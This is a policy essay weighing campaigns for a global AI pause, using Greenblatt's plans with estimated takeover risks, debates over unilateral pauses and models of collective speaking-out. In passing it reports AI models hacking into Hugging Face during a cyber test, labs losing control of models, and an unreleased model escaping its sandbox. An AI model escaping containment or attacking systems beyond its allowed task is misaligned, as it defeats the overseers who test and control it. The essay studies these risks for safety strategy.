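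Someone still has to decide whether the condition has been met. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all said they would stop in certain circumstances, and in August 2026 Senator Sanders wrote to their heads to tell them that those circumstances had arrived. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier* (2026), reported that OpenAI had just declared that one model had reached its "critical" threshold. The company locked the model down and took extra precautions, but had no interest in an extended pause. A company that sets and judges its own condition can therefore declare it met without halting in the way campaigners expected.

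The other drawback is that a conditional demand is harder to fit on a placard. Shah guessed that a public campaign has room for about five words, and admitted that this gives a simple pause a big advantage. Elmore considers "Pause NOW" the strongest and clearest message, and thinks that talk of delay makes agreement harder to reach. A campaign aimed at voters may need her slogan, but one aimed at experts can use a slightly longer message.

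In July 2026 employees of the frontier companies asked the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In their letter, "Pacing the Frontier", they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. In the 2025 thread *Safety researchers should take public stance*, Nanda had said he would be shocked if more than 50 employees would publicly ask the world to shut down every AI company, including their own. The 2026 request was much milder, so it doesn't prove him wrong, but it suggests that far more insiders will ask for the ability to stop AI development than will ask to stop it.

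### What followed the 2023 letter

Later appeals attracted more support than the failed 2023 letter, which is evidence against the idea that asking too early uses up political will. After the letter, companies trained models far beyond GPT-4 and no catastrophe followed, which could have discredited its signatories. Yet the superintelligence statement of October 2025 drew more signatures, and the Center for AI Safety listed religious leaders and the world's two most cited scientists among those who signed. By the following summer, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the companies' own founders and chief scientists were increasingly supporting a cause once led by sceptics, academics and opponents of data centres.

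This is evidence against the idea that one failed request ruins the next, but it doesn't show that the 2023 letter built the later support. AI improved enormously in between, and people may have reacted to that. Barnett noticed in 2023 that calls for strict AI rules had suddenly become common, and attributed this mostly to better AI and more public attention. If he was right, political will depends mainly on events, and early campaigns don't use up or create much of it. In the original example, the later chance would stay at 15%, and asking twice would be slightly better than waiting.

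There are hints that the word "pause" became a burden. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (2026), praised the employees' letter for separating "pacing" from earlier terms such as pause, slowdown and shutdown, because this let people sign without thinking the time to act had come. Perhaps earlier campaigns had made the old words unwelcome inside AI companies. But Dean Ball of OpenAI said that he and most of the signatories he knew had in mind a temporary slowdown, to a rate of progress still much faster than today's. They would have had good reason to avoid the word "pause" even if nobody had campaigned for one.

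### Whether the awaited evidence has arrived

People who wanted to wait in 2023 or 2025 were mostly waiting for clearer evidence of danger, AI that could help with safety research, and more political will. By late 2026 there was a good deal of each.

The evidence of danger became much clearer in July, when OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. The investigation revealed that OpenAI had spent months training models that had access to what was effectively a shared message board. According to Sanders, Anthropic and Meta then reviewed their own systems and reported that they had also lost control of their models.

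AI had also become useful to researchers. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the letter's signatories and their comments posted on GitHub, includes a note from Alex Cloud of Anthropic. Cloud said that a year earlier he had written his own code, but now he gave Claude high-level instructions and it ran experiments faster than he ever could have alone. One commentator whom Mowshowitz quoted used to think that slowing down was pointless, since a year's pause at the time of GPT-2 would have changed nothing. After seeing how much AI agents sped up the best alignment researchers, this person thought it was now late enough for a pause to help, and that an extra six months might decide how things turned out.

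Mowshowitz moved in the same direction. Before the Hugging Face attack, he thought it would be premature to force companies to slow down. Afterwards, he thought OpenAI in particular might need to stop and fix severe alignment problems. But he didn't yet agree with Geoffrey Irving, who argued that it was no longer rational for anyone to do capabilities research at a frontier company, and that if even one company stopped, it would be easier for others to do the same. He said he was much less confident about this disagreement than two weeks earlier.

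Nanda and Shah both signed the employees' letter, and neither had to change his mind to sign. Shah had favoured a conditional pause since 2023. Nanda, who had dismissed a ban as politically hopeless, said only that the pace might need to change and that this would take preparation, so having the option was obviously good. Other signatories disagreed about the urgency. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic didn't think the current pace was dangerous yet, while David Clyde of OpenAI was afraid of every path that didn't include a negotiated slowdown soon.

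An Anthropic employee in the 2025 thread was more specific about what would change their behaviour. They were about 70% confident that a decades-long global moratorium would be better than the present course, rising to 80% if it started later. They didn't campaign for one in 2025, but were keen to prepare for a push after "warning shots" or a large rise in public support. The Hugging Face attack looks like a warning shot, though it was mild compared with the disasters that people in AI safety fear. Anyone waiting for a warning shot needs to decide in advance how bad it has to be, because after each incident they could say that a worse one would make a better case.

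## The objection that effort is better spent on other plans

Someone can think that a global pause is achievable, that asking for one is safe and that the time is right, and still decline to campaign because they could do more good in another way. This objection is about opportunity cost, C in the sum above. Other critics claim that campaigning interferes with the fallback plan, which would make F negative. Critics who cite opportunity cost have to name a better use of the same time or money, while those who claim interference have to explain how a campaign harms other people's safety work.

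### Greenblatt's plans

Much of the argument about opportunity cost uses five plans from *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025), which orders them by the political will they need. Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

| Plan | Who supplies the will | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| A | Many governments, cooperating closely | About ten years of heavy investment in safety while AI advances slowly |
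| B | The US government | One to three years of extra time for safety work |
| C | The leading AI company | Two to nine months of safety work, then a hurried handoff |
| D | A small team inside a company | A little compute for safety research and for preparing a plausibly safe handoff |
| E | Almost nobody | Very little, so the priority is to create political will |

In a handoff, humans hand the remaining safety work to AI systems. Greenblatt estimated the risk that misaligned AI takes over at 7% under Plan A, about 45% under Plan D and 75% under Plan E. Plan D is roughly today's world, in which perhaps ten people at each company are trying to introduce safety measures.

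Greenblatt weighed how likely each plan was and advised people to concentrate on Plans C and D, where much depends on the staff and leaders of AI companies. This work includes more than technical research, because moving a company from Plan D to Plan C requires persuading its leaders to spend months of their lead on safety, which also takes political will.

His figures allow a rough comparison of campaigning and research. Suppose Plan D is 50% likely, a number invented for this example. A campaign that moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A lowers the overall risk of takeover by 0.01 × (45 − 7) = 0.38 percentage points. To match that, a research team would have to lower the risk within Plan D by 0.76 points, because its work only helps in the half of cases where Plan D happens. It isn't obvious which of these would be easier to achieve.

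Greenblatt has since become less optimistic about Plan A. In 2026 he put the risk under it at about 19%, with Plan D still at about 45%. On these numbers, the campaign's one-point shift reduces the overall risk by only 0.26 points, and the research team can match it by cutting the risk within Plan D by 0.52 points. Campaigning for Plan A is therefore about a third less valuable than before, even though the politics haven't changed.

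The newer estimates come from *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, with Greenblatt as a co-author. The group had earlier written AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* presents the new scenario as the group's positive vision. The scenario depends entirely on the United States and China reaching an agreement by 2029. One reader wanted it to include more about what to do if AI's ability to improve itself stalled, since a long slowdown might then have large drawbacks and prevent little harm.

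In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?*, Herd and cousin_it (2026) debated this choice. Seth Herd favoured work to reduce misalignment risk over joining pause efforts. They exchanged statements in private and revised them until both were ready to publish. Each convinced the other on many points, and they ended much closer together. It probably helped that they asked how to divide the effort, since each new person adds less to a side as it gets more crowded.

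Alignment research is useful whether or not a pause comes. Companies will need better methods quickly if there is no pause, and even during one, somebody still has to find those methods before development can safely resume. But research only reduces risk if companies use it.

### The case that political will is scarcer than research

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, argued in 2026 that the field is short of political will, not ideas. He complained that plans like Greenblatt's treat political will as fixed, when advocates can change it. CeSIA does the kind of work he wants funded, so he told readers to give his view less weight.

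Segerie began with measures that companies know about and don't use. SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies on how they manage risk, gives its highest overall score, 35%, to Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practices of all its rivals would score 59% without any new research. He also cited Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who used to think that solving misalignment would take a brilliant insight. Shlegeris now thinks that about 40 fairly easy measures would probably remove much of the problem, but he has become far more doubtful that companies will find the time for them.

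Segerie guessed that at least a third of the policymakers he had met in international forums had never had a conversation about the danger. His team searched 1,534 submissions to a United Nations dialogue on AI and found that about 7% raised some concern about losing control of it, while fewer than 1% mentioned anything like human extinction. By mid-2026, 40 members of the US Congress had publicly discussed artificial general intelligence or loss of control, up from a handful in early 2023. He counted only about three who had introduced a bill.

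Few people are trying to change this. By one 2025 estimate, the equivalent of about 203 people worked full time on AI governance research in the United States and about 56 on advocacy, or 3.6 researchers for every advocate. Segerie would like equal numbers, or perhaps even three advocates for every researcher. He also expects AI to speed up research much more than the work of getting people to agree, so the shortage of advocates should get worse.

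These figures show that advocacy is neglected, but not that it works. Segerie himself cited a study in which ten-minute doorstep conversations, among the most effective methods tested, moved people's attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concluded that policymakers need to hear the same message several times from independent people. That is plausible, but it also means that persuading each policymaker takes a lot of effort. His most encouraging example comes from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI brought together members of parliament from several parties and prompted a series of hearings on superintelligence. However, a government would have to give up far more to agree to a pause than to hold hearings.

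Someone could accept all of this and still not campaign for a pause. Segerie mainly wants people to talk to the 100 to 1,000 officials and other leaders whose beliefs will decide what governments do. He thinks uniting behind one demand may matter more than which demand advocates choose, and he would be happy with an international agency or a set of red lines that no developer may cross. A person who agreed with him might lobby full-time for one of those, and that lobbying would be part of C.

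### What a pause campaign costs

Pause groups spend very little compared with the AI industry. PauseAI has spent under $600,000 since 2023. If a donor believes that $1 million of safety research lowers the risk of takeover by 0.01 percentage points, PauseAI would match research by having lowered that risk by 0.006 points. On Greenblatt's newer figures, that would require raising the chance of getting Plan A instead of Plan D by about 0.023 percentage points, or one chance in 4,300. For a donor who thinks research is ten times as effective, the required increase would be one chance in 430.

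Nobody can measure an effect that small, so the donor can't know whether PauseAI achieved it. The calculation does show that a cheap campaign can be worthwhile even if it will almost certainly fail. But it averages over money that PauseAI has already spent, and the next dollar might do more or less. Michael Dickens, who reviewed the field as a donor in 2025, found advocacy far more neglected than research and thought that the few advocacy groups got little support from grant-makers. A donation usually does more good in a neglected field. But some of those groups may be short of money because grant-makers reviewed them and were not impressed.

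PauseAI's budget also leaves out its volunteers' time. If each of the 300 people at its London protest gave up four hours, the protest took 1,200 hours, or about 30 weeks of full-time work. How much useful work this displaced depends on what those people would have done instead.

### Who should campaign

In economics, a person has a comparative advantage in a task if they give up less than others do by taking it on. Suppose a researcher could produce ten units of research or six of advocacy in a year, while an organiser could produce one of research or four of advocacy. The researcher is better at both, but gives up about 1.7 units of research for each unit of advocacy, while the organiser gives up only 0.25. A movement that wants both should therefore keep the researcher on research.

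The objection is therefore a good reason for a skilled alignment researcher not to become a full-time organiser, but a weak reason for most people to skip a march. A teacher who gives PauseAI a Saturday would not otherwise have spent it on alignment. The objection also applies only weakly to would-be researchers who can't find a post. Segerie noted that applications to AI safety training programmes had multiplied many times over, and doubted that the field was growing fast enough to employ everyone. For donors, the alternative is usually another nonprofit, since few could pay for a safety team inside a frontier company.

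The best use of effort is harder to judge for employees of frontier companies. They can do safety work that outsiders can't, but they can also put pressure on chief executives who have access to heads of state. Segerie thought it would probably be very effective for them to sign statements, object on the record when their employer weakens a safety pledge, or even resign in public. But a resignation removes a safety-minded person from a company that may be about to make dangerous decisions, so this form of campaigning may be harmful as well as a poor use of someone's time.

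### What "Against SURA" opposes

Scott Alexander made the best-known version of the interference argument in "Against SURA", published on the forum LessWrong in late 2026. SURA stands for "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", his name for a strategy he thought was becoming the consensus among many people worried about AI. *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the definition. Under SURA, companies that take alignment seriously should stop, even if they expect the race to continue without them. Employees who take it seriously should quit, it says, even if they work on alignment and think their company is better than its competitors. Countries that take it seriously should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if they expect others, such as China, to carry on. Alexander objects that SURA includes no plan for what happens if the race continues.

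He supports working for a global pause, and his first choice is for everyone, including governments, to agree to stop together. His earlier dialogue, *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, distinguishes this from stopping alone. In it, a supporter proposes that America and China both slow the training of new models while people keep using existing ones. The opponent repeatedly replies that China will race ahead while America pauses. The exasperated supporter would be glad to discuss real problems with a mutual pause, such as secret cheating, but can't get the opponent to stop talking about a unilateral one.

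Alexander calls his preferred strategy Plan A and the alternative Plan C, but he doesn't use the letters as Greenblatt does. His Plan A covers every strategy that involves working for a global pause. His Plan C covers everything else, so it seems to include Greenblatt's Plans B, C, D and E. The names "global-pause plan" and "fallback" are clearer.

The global-pause plan needs public awareness, politicians who understand the danger, and technology for checking that everyone has stopped. The fallback mainly needs companies that care about alignment. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, describes how the fallback would work. Safety-minded companies would race to get as far ahead of the others as possible. When AI was about to become really dangerous, they would agree to pause together and devote themselves to making one AI as safe as possible.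 They would release it at the last moment before the less careful companies caught up.

The length of such a pause depends on how far ahead the companies are, as with the "surgical" pause that Alexander described in 2023. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that America's frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If every American company joined, the pause might last most of a year. If only the careful ones joined, they would have to restart when the nearest careless American company caught up, which could be very soon. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use, while Greenblatt's Plan C assumed at least two months.

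### How stopping alone could damage the fallback

Alexander thinks a global pause would be best but probably won't happen, so many of the good outcomes will have to come from the fallback. He argues that if a careful company stops now, it gives up the lead that would let it pause later. If its safety-minded employees quit, their less worried colleagues will decide when AI has become dangerous and what to do about it. His reasoning resembles Shulman's argument against a slowdown by the United States alone. Alexander also thinks that SURA reduces the chance of a global pause.

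Nicholas Decker's *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026) supports him with an argument from economics. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this didn't affect his views. He argues that companies can reduce risk by paying for more monitoring or by delaying when something looks wrong, but can do this only if they are ahead of their competitors and have some market power. If the leaders paused, the companies behind would catch up and everyone would take more risks. This is a sensible objection to a pause by the leaders alone, but in a global pause the followers would stop too, so the leaders would not need to be ahead.

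The damage has to be weighed against any increase in the chance of a global pause. A commenter on a related post wanted to see critics of unilateral pauses put numbers on this, and suggested what they might look like: a 30% chance of aligning AI with the help of AI, and a unilateral pause that makes a global one only 3 points more likely. Suppose also that the chance of a global pause starts at 5% and that a global pause has a 90% chance of ending well. If nobody stops alone, the chance of a good outcome is:

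0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 30% = 33%

The fallback supplies 28.5 of those 33 points. If someone does stop alone, the chance of a global pause rises to 8%, and the fallback's chance of success changes to f. Stopping alone is then worthwhile only when:

0.08 × 90% + 0.92 × f > 33%

This requires f to stay above about 28%. The answer changes a great deal for people who have less faith in the fallback:

| Fallback's chance of success if nobody stops alone | Share of good outcomes that come from the fallback | Lowest chance at which stopping alone still breaks even |
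|---|---|---|
| 30% | 86% | 28.0% |
| 10% | 68% | 7.4% |
| 3% | 39% | 0.2% |

Someone in the top row would lose overall by weakening the fallback by more than about two points, while someone in the bottom row could almost destroy it and still gain. It therefore makes sense that Alexander lists despair about alignment among the beliefs that might justify SURA. He also lists the beliefs that racing is simply wrong, that it uses up valuable time, and that people who quit help to raise awareness and bring about a pause.

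### Whether the two plans compete

Mowshowitz agrees with more of this than his title suggests. He accepts that a global pause probably won't happen, that many of the good outcomes would come from the fallback, and that this is Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that extreme forms of SURA could hurt the fallback. But he thinks most of the disputed actions help both plans, though not equally. He expects that reasonable pressure on companies to stop would help even the fallback, though he isn't sure.

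He is probably right about raising awareness. The fallback depends on executives being willing to give up a lead worth billions of dollars, and they seem more likely to do it if their employees, customers and governments are worried too. Carlsmith gives a more general reason to expect the plans to help each other. He lists three things that make advanced AI safer: better safety methods, better ways of measuring risk, and the ability to hold development back when necessary. Each is more useful when the others are strong. A pause achieves little if nobody does safety research during it, and good measurements of risk are little use to a company that can't slow down.

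The AI Futures Project has worked on both plans. According to *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, the project's scenario about a global agreement has a supplement on what a responsible company should do in a Plan C world. The supplement's writers call it a very rough draft, so preparing for both plans may have meant doing one of them less thoroughly. But having less effort to spend on one plan doesn't show that either plan damaged the other.

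Mowshowitz also points out that a movement can support both plans without each member having to support both. An organiser can work only on a treaty while an engineer works only on alignment. Their efforts conflict only if the organiser persuades the engineer to leave alignment work.

### Whether stopping alone can be limited

In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Geoffrey Irving (2026) accuses Alexander of attacking the weakest version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's version, a frontier company announces that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities experiments too. It moves the staff to alignment or product improvement instead of firing them, and resumes training if other companies don't follow. A company can do this more easily than join a coordinated pause, because it can define the pause to suit its own teams and projects and work out a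 common definition with others later.

This answers the charge that SURA has no plan for a race that continues, because the company plans to rejoin it. But pausing can still weaken that fallback, since a company that stops for three months when it is three months ahead has no lead left when it restarts. The time isn't wasted if its researchers made progress on alignment, but the company has used up its lead early, and Alexander would rather it used the lead when AI is most dangerous.

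OpenAI did something similar in August 2026. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company paused its frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a closed testing environment. A frontier company can evidently stop training by itself and on its own terms. But OpenAI was responding to an accident in its own systems, not to a request from campaigners, so the episode provides little evidence about whether one company's pause would persuade others to join.

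Irving also questions the idea that companies will find it easier to promise a conditional pause than to begin a real one. To keep a conditional promise, a company has to decide whether its rivals have stopped, using ambiguous evidence and guesses about what they will do next. He doesn't think companies tend to act on such evidence. This is a problem for the conditional promise that Stop the AI Race wants from chief executives, because every company could keep its word and still go on training if none of them was convinced that the rest had stopped.

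### Whether the fallback amounts to racing

Buterin, who claims only medium confidence, objects to the fallback itself. In *Contra Scott on SURA* he compares it with the view of an American tech entrepreneur who openly wants to win the race. Alexander's tone is much more thoughtful, but Buterin thinks the two plans are basically the same: powerful AI is dangerous, we are the good guys, so we should build it first. He blames a change in the San Francisco Bay Area's AI scene, which he thinks used to look for principles that everyone could share and now prefers to help a small group win.

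He bases this on Alexander's own earlier writing. In the 2010s Alexander urged people to settle disputes with methods that work better for those who are right, such as logical debate, and to avoid methods that work equally well for anyone, such as violence. Racing to build powerful AI seems to be the second kind of method, because any company can do it and believe that it is the careful one.

Buterin's description is fair until the critical moment. A company that follows the fallback and a company that only wants to win would both train the largest models they could. They differ in what they would do next, and outsiders have to take that on trust. A Chinese official who saw America's most safety-conscious companies trying to widen their lead might reasonably doubt that America wanted a treaty. If so, each plan interferes with the other, and pursuing the fallback makes a global pause less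 likely.

Alexander replied that he had said many times that his first choice was a mutual pause and his second was a pause among the most safety-minded companies. He accepted that the companies might fail to agree on one. But he had never thought that people who fail to strike a bargain should then press the better side to surrender. *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes his comparisons. Alexander dislikes both American parties but supports the Democrats as the lesser evil, and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out. He hates war but wouldn't ask Ukrainian soldiers to desert. He would like every country to give up nuclear weapons, but wouldn't want one country to give them up while its enemies keep theirs.

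Ben Pace thinks these comparisons leave out what is wrong with the better side. In one of his own comparisons, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, planning to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that had stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too. In another, a safety company decides to build a doomsday device because it employs more upstanding people than the company already building one.

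Which comparisons fit depends on how much safer AI would be if a careful company built it. If care would reduce the chance of disaster from 50% to 10%, it matters a great deal who wins, and Alexander's comparison with voting is reasonable. If care would only reduce it to 45%, the careful company is doing nearly the same dangerous thing as its rival, and Pace's comparison with a doomsday device is closer. Analogies can't settle how much care would help, because that depends on how hard alignment is. Both men's comparisons are about whether to join the race or leave it, and both men would prefer that nobody raced.

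### Which pause campaigns the dispute affects

"Against SURA" gives no reason to avoid campaigning for a treaty, and Alexander supports such campaigns. The only part of his argument that could count against them is his general claim that actions that help bring about a global pause often hurt the fallback. Mowshowitz denies that awareness usually does this kind of harm, so his reply is the most relevant to advocacy for a global pause. Irving's reply mostly concerns what a single company should do, apart from his doubts about conditional promises. Buterin's reply is relevant to advocacy only if racing for a lead makes other governments less willing to negotiate.

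Alexander's objection does apply to some demands that pause campaigners make in addition to a treaty. PauseAI's call for individual countries to act now is close to the third part of his definition, and so is the unilateral pause in Sanders and Casar's bill. Stop AI's demand that the government shut down OpenAI would remove one competitor without stopping the others. The objection has less force against Ban RSI, because Anthropic could give up recursive self-improvement and still develop AI in other ways.

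PauseAI could avoid most of the objection by asking each country to offer to pause if the others do, rather than to start alone. This would make the campaign somewhat more complicated, and Irving's problem of deciding whether everyone else had really stopped would return. Governments are better placed than companies to solve that problem, because a treaty can give them inspectors.

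## The reply that withholding support makes a pause less likely

Some people want a global pause but don't call for one because they think it is infeasible. Campaigners reply that this silence helps make it infeasible. Suppose most experts on AI risk think a pause would be better than the present course but expect governments to refuse, so they recommend milder policies and rarely mention a pause. Politicians who wonder whether experts want a pause hear hardly anyone ask for one, and conclude that it is a fringe idea. The politicians do nothing, and the experts take this as confirmation that they were right about the politics.

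This reply concerns Δg, the term in the earlier sum for a campaign's effect on the chance of a good pause. An expert who estimates Δg usually asks what would happen if they alone spoke up, and the answer can be accurate but misleading. Suppose one expert speaking alone raises the chance by 0.0001 percentage points, but 500 speaking together would raise it by one point. Each of the 500 then contributes an average of 0.002 points, twenty times what any of them could achieve alone. Every one of them could reasonably stay silent because speaking alone would achieve so little, and the one-point increase would be lost.

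### Who makes the argument

Grace (2022) made an early version of this reply in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She found that people who feared extinction from AI had mostly dismissed the idea of slowing it down without examining it, and she agreed with another writer that the topic was almost taboo. The same people had spent more than a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence, yet they thought trying to coordinate large numbers of people was delusional. Grace called this a "can't do attitude". She compared it to a friend who, when invited to the beach, objects that a package might arrive, then that it is windy, then that a jacket needs washing. If Eliezer Yudkowsky had treated alignment that way in 2005, she thought, he would have given up when he noticed the obstacles, and there would be no AI safety community.

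Grace mainly asked for more thought. She tentatively guessed that some efforts to slow AI would be good, but said she could go either way.

In 2023 Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, complained that too many of the investors, politicians and members of the AI safety community with whom they had discussed a moratorium told them that stopping would be great but was infeasible. These people said they would publicly promote something feasible instead, to avoid sounding extreme. Leahy and Alfour said that because such people talked much more about responsible scaling policies than about stopping, others kept telling the two of them that they were a minority even among those who worried about AI. They said the community could not coordinate even to say that progress should stop, and they argued that anyone who felt trapped by the Overton window was part of it.

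Leahy and Alfour also imagined how the silence might end. A large funder and a respected research group would announce that a sane world would stop. Safety staff at the AI companies would repeat the message, followed by company heads who agreed. Everyone could then start working towards a shared plan.

Mateusz Bagiński and Samuel Buteau gave the most detailed version of the argument in 2025. They addressed people who had joined frontier companies to make them safer but would prefer a ban on dangerous AI to the current race. Such people often reason that the race will continue anyway, so they should improve it from the inside. Bagiński and Buteau asked them to say publicly that the world should coordinate not to build such systems, even if they kept their jobs and went on competing in the meantime. They pointed out that during the Cold War the United States didn't cut its nuclear arsenal alone,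 but Americans made it clear that they would support an enforced agreement with the other side.

Their model was the stag hunt, a game in which hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but each can catch a rabbit alone. A hunter who expects the others to chase rabbits should chase rabbits too, even if everyone would prefer the stag. To switch to hunting stag, the hunters need common knowledge that enough of them want to, which requires some of them to say so.

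Bagiński and Buteau also wanted companies to let employees speak without retaliation. They asked the wider AI safety community to praise people who joined a company and spoke out, and to be deeply sceptical of the motives of those who joined and stayed quiet. They thought the personal sacrifice of speaking out had one benefit, because it made the speaker's commitment more believable.

### How one person can decide whether a group speaks

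*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) sets out the theory behind this argument. It studies decisions that depend on how many other people have already made them, such as whether to join a strike or leave a boring lecture. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person does, which is the point where the benefits of acting begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Thresholds range from zero, for someone who will act even if nobody else has, to 100%, for someone who never acts.

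Granovetter's main example was a crowd that might riot, but his model applies equally well to experts who might call for a pause. If there are 100 experts, one at each threshold from 0 to 99, the expert with threshold 0 speaks first. This is enough for the expert with threshold 1 to speak, those two are enough for the expert with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If one expert's threshold rises from 1 to 2, the first expert still speaks, but everyone else is waiting for at least two people, so nobody joins in. The average threshold rises only from 49.5 to 49.51. A journalist would probably describe the first group as united and the second as one eccentric surrounded by people who disagreed. Granovetter warned that it is hazardous to infer what individuals want from what a group does.

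A simple equation describes both cases. If r(t) is the share of people who have spoken by step t, and F(x) is the share whose thresholds are at or below x, then:

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)]

The process stops when F(r) = r. In the second group, 1% have spoken after the first step, and only 1% have thresholds of 1% or less, so the share stays at 1%.

Granovetter also found this sensitivity when thresholds follow a bell curve. Suppose they average 25 in a group of 100. If their standard deviation is 12, only about four people end up acting, but if it is 13, nearly everyone does. The more varied group has a few more people who will act early, and they bring in the rest.

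Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) simulated groups whose members sometimes acted too early or too late, with an error rate averaging about 3%. It drew thresholds for many groups of 100 from a bell curve close to the point where Granovetter's result flips. Nearly everyone acted in only a quarter of the groups without errors, but in all of them within 25 steps with errors. A few people acting too soon filled the gaps between thresholds that would otherwise have stopped the process.

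With errors, everyone in groups of 1,000 was acting within ten steps, but the result in groups of ten remained hard to predict. Macy and Evtushenko concluded that the leader of a small group should make sure the people most willing to start are present, while the leader of a large one should build enthusiasm and be patient. If they are right, the absence of one person willing to speak up could keep a safety team of ten silent, but would matter much less in a movement of thousands.

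### Why people hide what they want

Granovetter took people's thresholds as given. The economist Timur Kuran explained how they could arise when people hide their views. In Kuran (1989), *Sparks and prairie fires*, people who dislike their government tend to hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. He called this preference falsification, which means expressing a preference in public that differs from one's private preference.

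In Kuran's model, each person weighs two things. They gain a better reputation by siding with a popular party, and they suffer when they betray their own beliefs. They ignore their effect on who wins, because it is tiny. Suppose x measures how far someone privately favours the opposition, from 0 to 1, and S is the share of people who publicly support it. In a simple version with invented numbers, reputation is worth ten times the share of people on the chosen side, and integrity is worth ten times the closeness of that side to the person's own view. The person backs the opposition when:

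10S + 10x > 10(1 − S) + 10(1 − x)

This simplifies to S > 1 − x. Someone whose private support is 0.8 speaks when more than 20% of others have spoken, and someone whose support is 0.6 speaks when more than 40% have. Each person therefore has a threshold, and it is lowest for those with the strongest private support.

The model explains why revolutions can surprise everyone. A CIA study in September 1977 described the Shah of Iran's position as very secure, but he fled sixteen months later. In spring 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini, who led the revolution, privately told associates that the Shah would survive. Early in 1917 Lenin told an audience in Switzerland that older men like himself wouldn't live to see Russia's revolution, which began within weeks. Historians could easily make each revolution look inevitable once it had exposed the hidden anger. *Now out of Never* applies the same explanation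 to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who hid their opposition misled even themselves about whether an uprising could succeed.

These examples encourage campaigners, but they are all revolutions that happened. They don't show how many regimes looked secure because people did support them, or how many hated governments survived for decades. *When Do Institutions Suddenly Collapse?* (2020), which uses computer simulations to test Kuran's model, describes such political cascades as possible but rare.

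Buteau described conversations with friends at AI companies who privately wanted an international agreement but thought they would lose their colleagues' respect, or even their jobs, if they said so. He told them that asking for a rule on every company was more loyal than asking their own employer to accept burdens alone. They understood the argument but didn't expect their colleagues to react logically.

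Another researcher, Steven Byrnes, worried that pushing for regulation would make AI researchers see safety people as "enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites". Grace replied that this was a fear of punishment and that safety people shouldn't describe it as a duty to cooperate. In a survey she cited, the median machine learning researcher gave AI a 5–10% chance of destroying humanity. Many of these researchers should therefore welcome more caution.

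Speaking out may be less risky than people fear. One person who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind recalled being afraid to speak publicly, but in hindsight often couldn't identify anything worth fearing. An Anthropic employee said they regularly expressed support for a moratorium inside the company with few social consequences, though they didn't expect this to be true everywhere.

Many researchers may also be quiet because, as in the stag hunt, they don't think speaking will achieve anything. An anonymous survey might draw honest answers from researchers who fear their colleagues' reactions, but those who think a pause is hopeless would first need evidence that others will act.

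### How badly people misjudge each other's views

Psychologists use the term pluralistic ignorance for a shared mistake about what most people think. Sparkman, Geiger and Weber (2022) measured the gap between actual and perceived support for climate policy in *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. They surveyed 6,119 US adults from a nationally representative panel, asking each person to estimate what percentage of Americans worried about climate change and what percentage supported each of several policies. They compared the average estimates with national polls from the same year, using the same descriptions of the policies.

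| Item | Actual share | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| Worry about climate change | 66% | 43% |
| A carbon tax on fossil fuel companies, returned to the public | 67% | 37% |
| Wind and solar power on public land | 80% | 43% |
| The Green New Deal | 66% | 38% |

Between 79% and 88% of people guessed too low on each question. Republicans guessed 5 to 12 points lower than Democrats, but both groups thought only a minority held these majority views. People were no better at judging opinion in their own state. Sparkman and colleagues suggested that perceptions might lag behind changes in opinion, especially when those changes have not yet led to a law.

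The pattern also appears outside the United States. For *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change* (2025), Geiger, Köhler and colleagues surveyed 3,653 adults in 11 countries, including China, India and Brazil. People in every country underestimated how many of their fellow citizens accepted that humans were causing climate change. The gap ranged from at least 7.5 percentage points in Indonesia to 20.8 in Brazil.

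Supporters' silence may not explain the whole gap between actual and perceived support. As Geiger and colleagues note, people generally underestimate large proportions and overestimate small ones. So if two-thirds of Americans support an AI pause, many people would probably guess a lower figure even if every supporter spoke openly.

The self-fulfilling argument also requires that correcting people's mistakes changes what they do. Geiger and colleagues tested this by giving some participants accurate figures on public agreement in their own country. Among participants who accepted human-caused climate change, the figures had little effect on whether they would change their lifestyles or want government to treat the issue as a higher priority. Their willingness to express their views rose by about 0.05 standard deviations, but the uncertainty range included zero. Some earlier experiments found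 clearer benefits, but many of them used invented figures, which may have made public agreement look stronger than it was.

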